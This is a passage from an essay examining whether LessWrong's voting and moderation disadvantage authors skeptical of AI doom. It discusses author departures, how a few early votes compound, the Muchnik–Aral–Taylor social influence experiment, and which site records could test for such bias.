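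Shah's evidence on votes is unusually good for a personal complaint because it compares posts by one author in one series, his sequence on how AI might learn human values. The third chapter gave his actual view, and he wrote the first two partly to bring along readers with other assumptions. The third chapter got fewer upvotes than most of the first two, which could be explained just by readers tending to drop out of a long series. But a few posts in the first chapter, about the difficulty of specifying goals correctly, also got fewer upvotes than their neighbors, and dropout explains those less well. Shah didn't give the scores, and the posts may have differed in interest or difficulty.

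Still, he said the main problem was the lack of people near his own viewpoint, rather than votes. He also said he felt obliged to answer criticism he probably wouldn't find useful, and writing was slow. He estimated that he and Turner came to understand each other about five times faster when they moved one technical disagreement to private messages. He planned to keep posting anyway.

Another researcher in the same discussion stayed away because he noticed that karma, whether high or low, affected his motivation and his taste in research. He didn't want to drift toward the average taste of LessWrong readers. A writer with unusual views might leave for the same reason without ever being downvoted, which makes this kind of loss especially hard to detect.

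Plenty of people who aren't skeptics have left as well. In 2025, *sunwillrise's Shortform* listed about ten prominent authors who had slowed down or stopped posting. The list included Turner and Quintin Pope, both well-known critics of the case for doom, but it also included Yudkowsky, who by then commented only every few months.

Gwern, who was also on the list, replied with his own reasons. He had built a website with features that LessWrong couldn't offer, had more essays to write than time, and got less out of arguing than he once had. He also thought the site had narrowed toward AI, leaving less room for his other subjects. He wrote that he would be suspicious of anyone who posted as much on LessWrong in 2025 as in 2015. Ben Pace, a member of the site team, suggested that any explanation should be weighed against the assumption that most people don't keep blogging for ten years.

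Pace's comparison is the right one. As with the rate-limited users, departures are evidence of bias only if skeptics leave at a higher rate than other authors. Even then, they could be leaving because of the replies or the other users rather than the votes.

### How a few early votes grow

Early votes can add to all of these losses, because they affect how many people see a post and how well its author expects it to do. Suppose two equally good posts would both reach 12 points in their first hour, but three early readers dislike one post's conclusion and each take 2 points off it. The posts now have 12 and 6 points. Since higher-scoring posts get more readers, suppose each later round of voting adds half of a post's current score. After four rounds, the posts have about 61 and 30 points. The gap has grown from 6 points to about 30, although later voters judged the posts equally good.

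Only three readers marked the post down for its stance. A regression would correctly show that the post lost 30 points, but a researcher would be wrong to infer from this that many readers had marked it down.

Early votes may also influence people who would have seen the post anyway. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested this in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), an experiment on a social news site. Over five months, they took 101,281 new comments and randomly gave 4,049 an immediate upvote and 1,942 an immediate downvote, leaving the rest alone.

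The first person to see an artificially upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see an untouched one. This advantage lasted, raising final ratings by the 25% that Gwern quoted. An artificial downvote made the next reader more likely to downvote, but it also made readers more likely to upvote, and the two effects roughly canceled out. The effect of artificial upvotes was clear in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics or information technology.

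In the closest thing to a replication, Glenski and Weninger's later pair of trials on Reddit, early downvotes did lasting harm. The harm therefore seems to depend on the site. Readers can correct an unfair downvote only if they still see the item, so correction should be less common on sites that push low-scoring items out of view.

LessWrong does this too, and its strong votes can weigh far more than the single-point votes in these experiments. In spring 2023, while the team was still building the page for rejections, moderators also used strong downvotes on new content that fell below their standard. A moderator could have heavily penalized a newcomer's post from those weeks before most readers saw it. But LessWrong users hesitate to push people below zero, and some upvote posts they think others have treated unfairly. Nobody seems to have measured which tendency is stronger on LessWrong.

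### What the site's own records could show

Outsiders can recover rejected posts from the public page and some deleted ones by downloading often. The rest of the evidence, if it still exists, is in LessWrong's own database:

| Loss | Record that would help |
|---|---|
| Drafts never posted | How many drafts each author started, and how many they published |
| Deleted or unlisted posts | The text, the score at the time, and when the last votes arrived |
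| Rate-limited users | The dates of each limit, and how much they wrote before and after |
| Authors who leave | Their last scores, and whether they still log in and read |
| Posts that sink early | The time and weight of each vote, and how many people had seen the post |

The records on drafts should be getting better. Since March 2026, LessWrong has saved new posts automatically while people type, so even an abandoned draft leaves a copy on the server. The team could count drafts from authors whose published posts coders had already labeled, and release only the totals. This would avoid the serious intrusion of reading people's private drafts to code their stance. If skeptics abandoned 60% of their drafts about AI and others abandoned 40%, that would suggest the published posts were missing some skeptical views, although skeptics might just be less sure of what they wanted to say.

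Vote times would help show whether authors left because of a bad reception or for other reasons. The team could check whether skeptics are more likely to stop posting after a low-scoring post than after a high-scoring one, and whether the difference is larger for them than for other authors. It could also ask former authors why they left, as the participant who opened the 2019 discussion suggested. No database could identify readers who never made an account because they thought their doubts about AI doom would be unwelcome.
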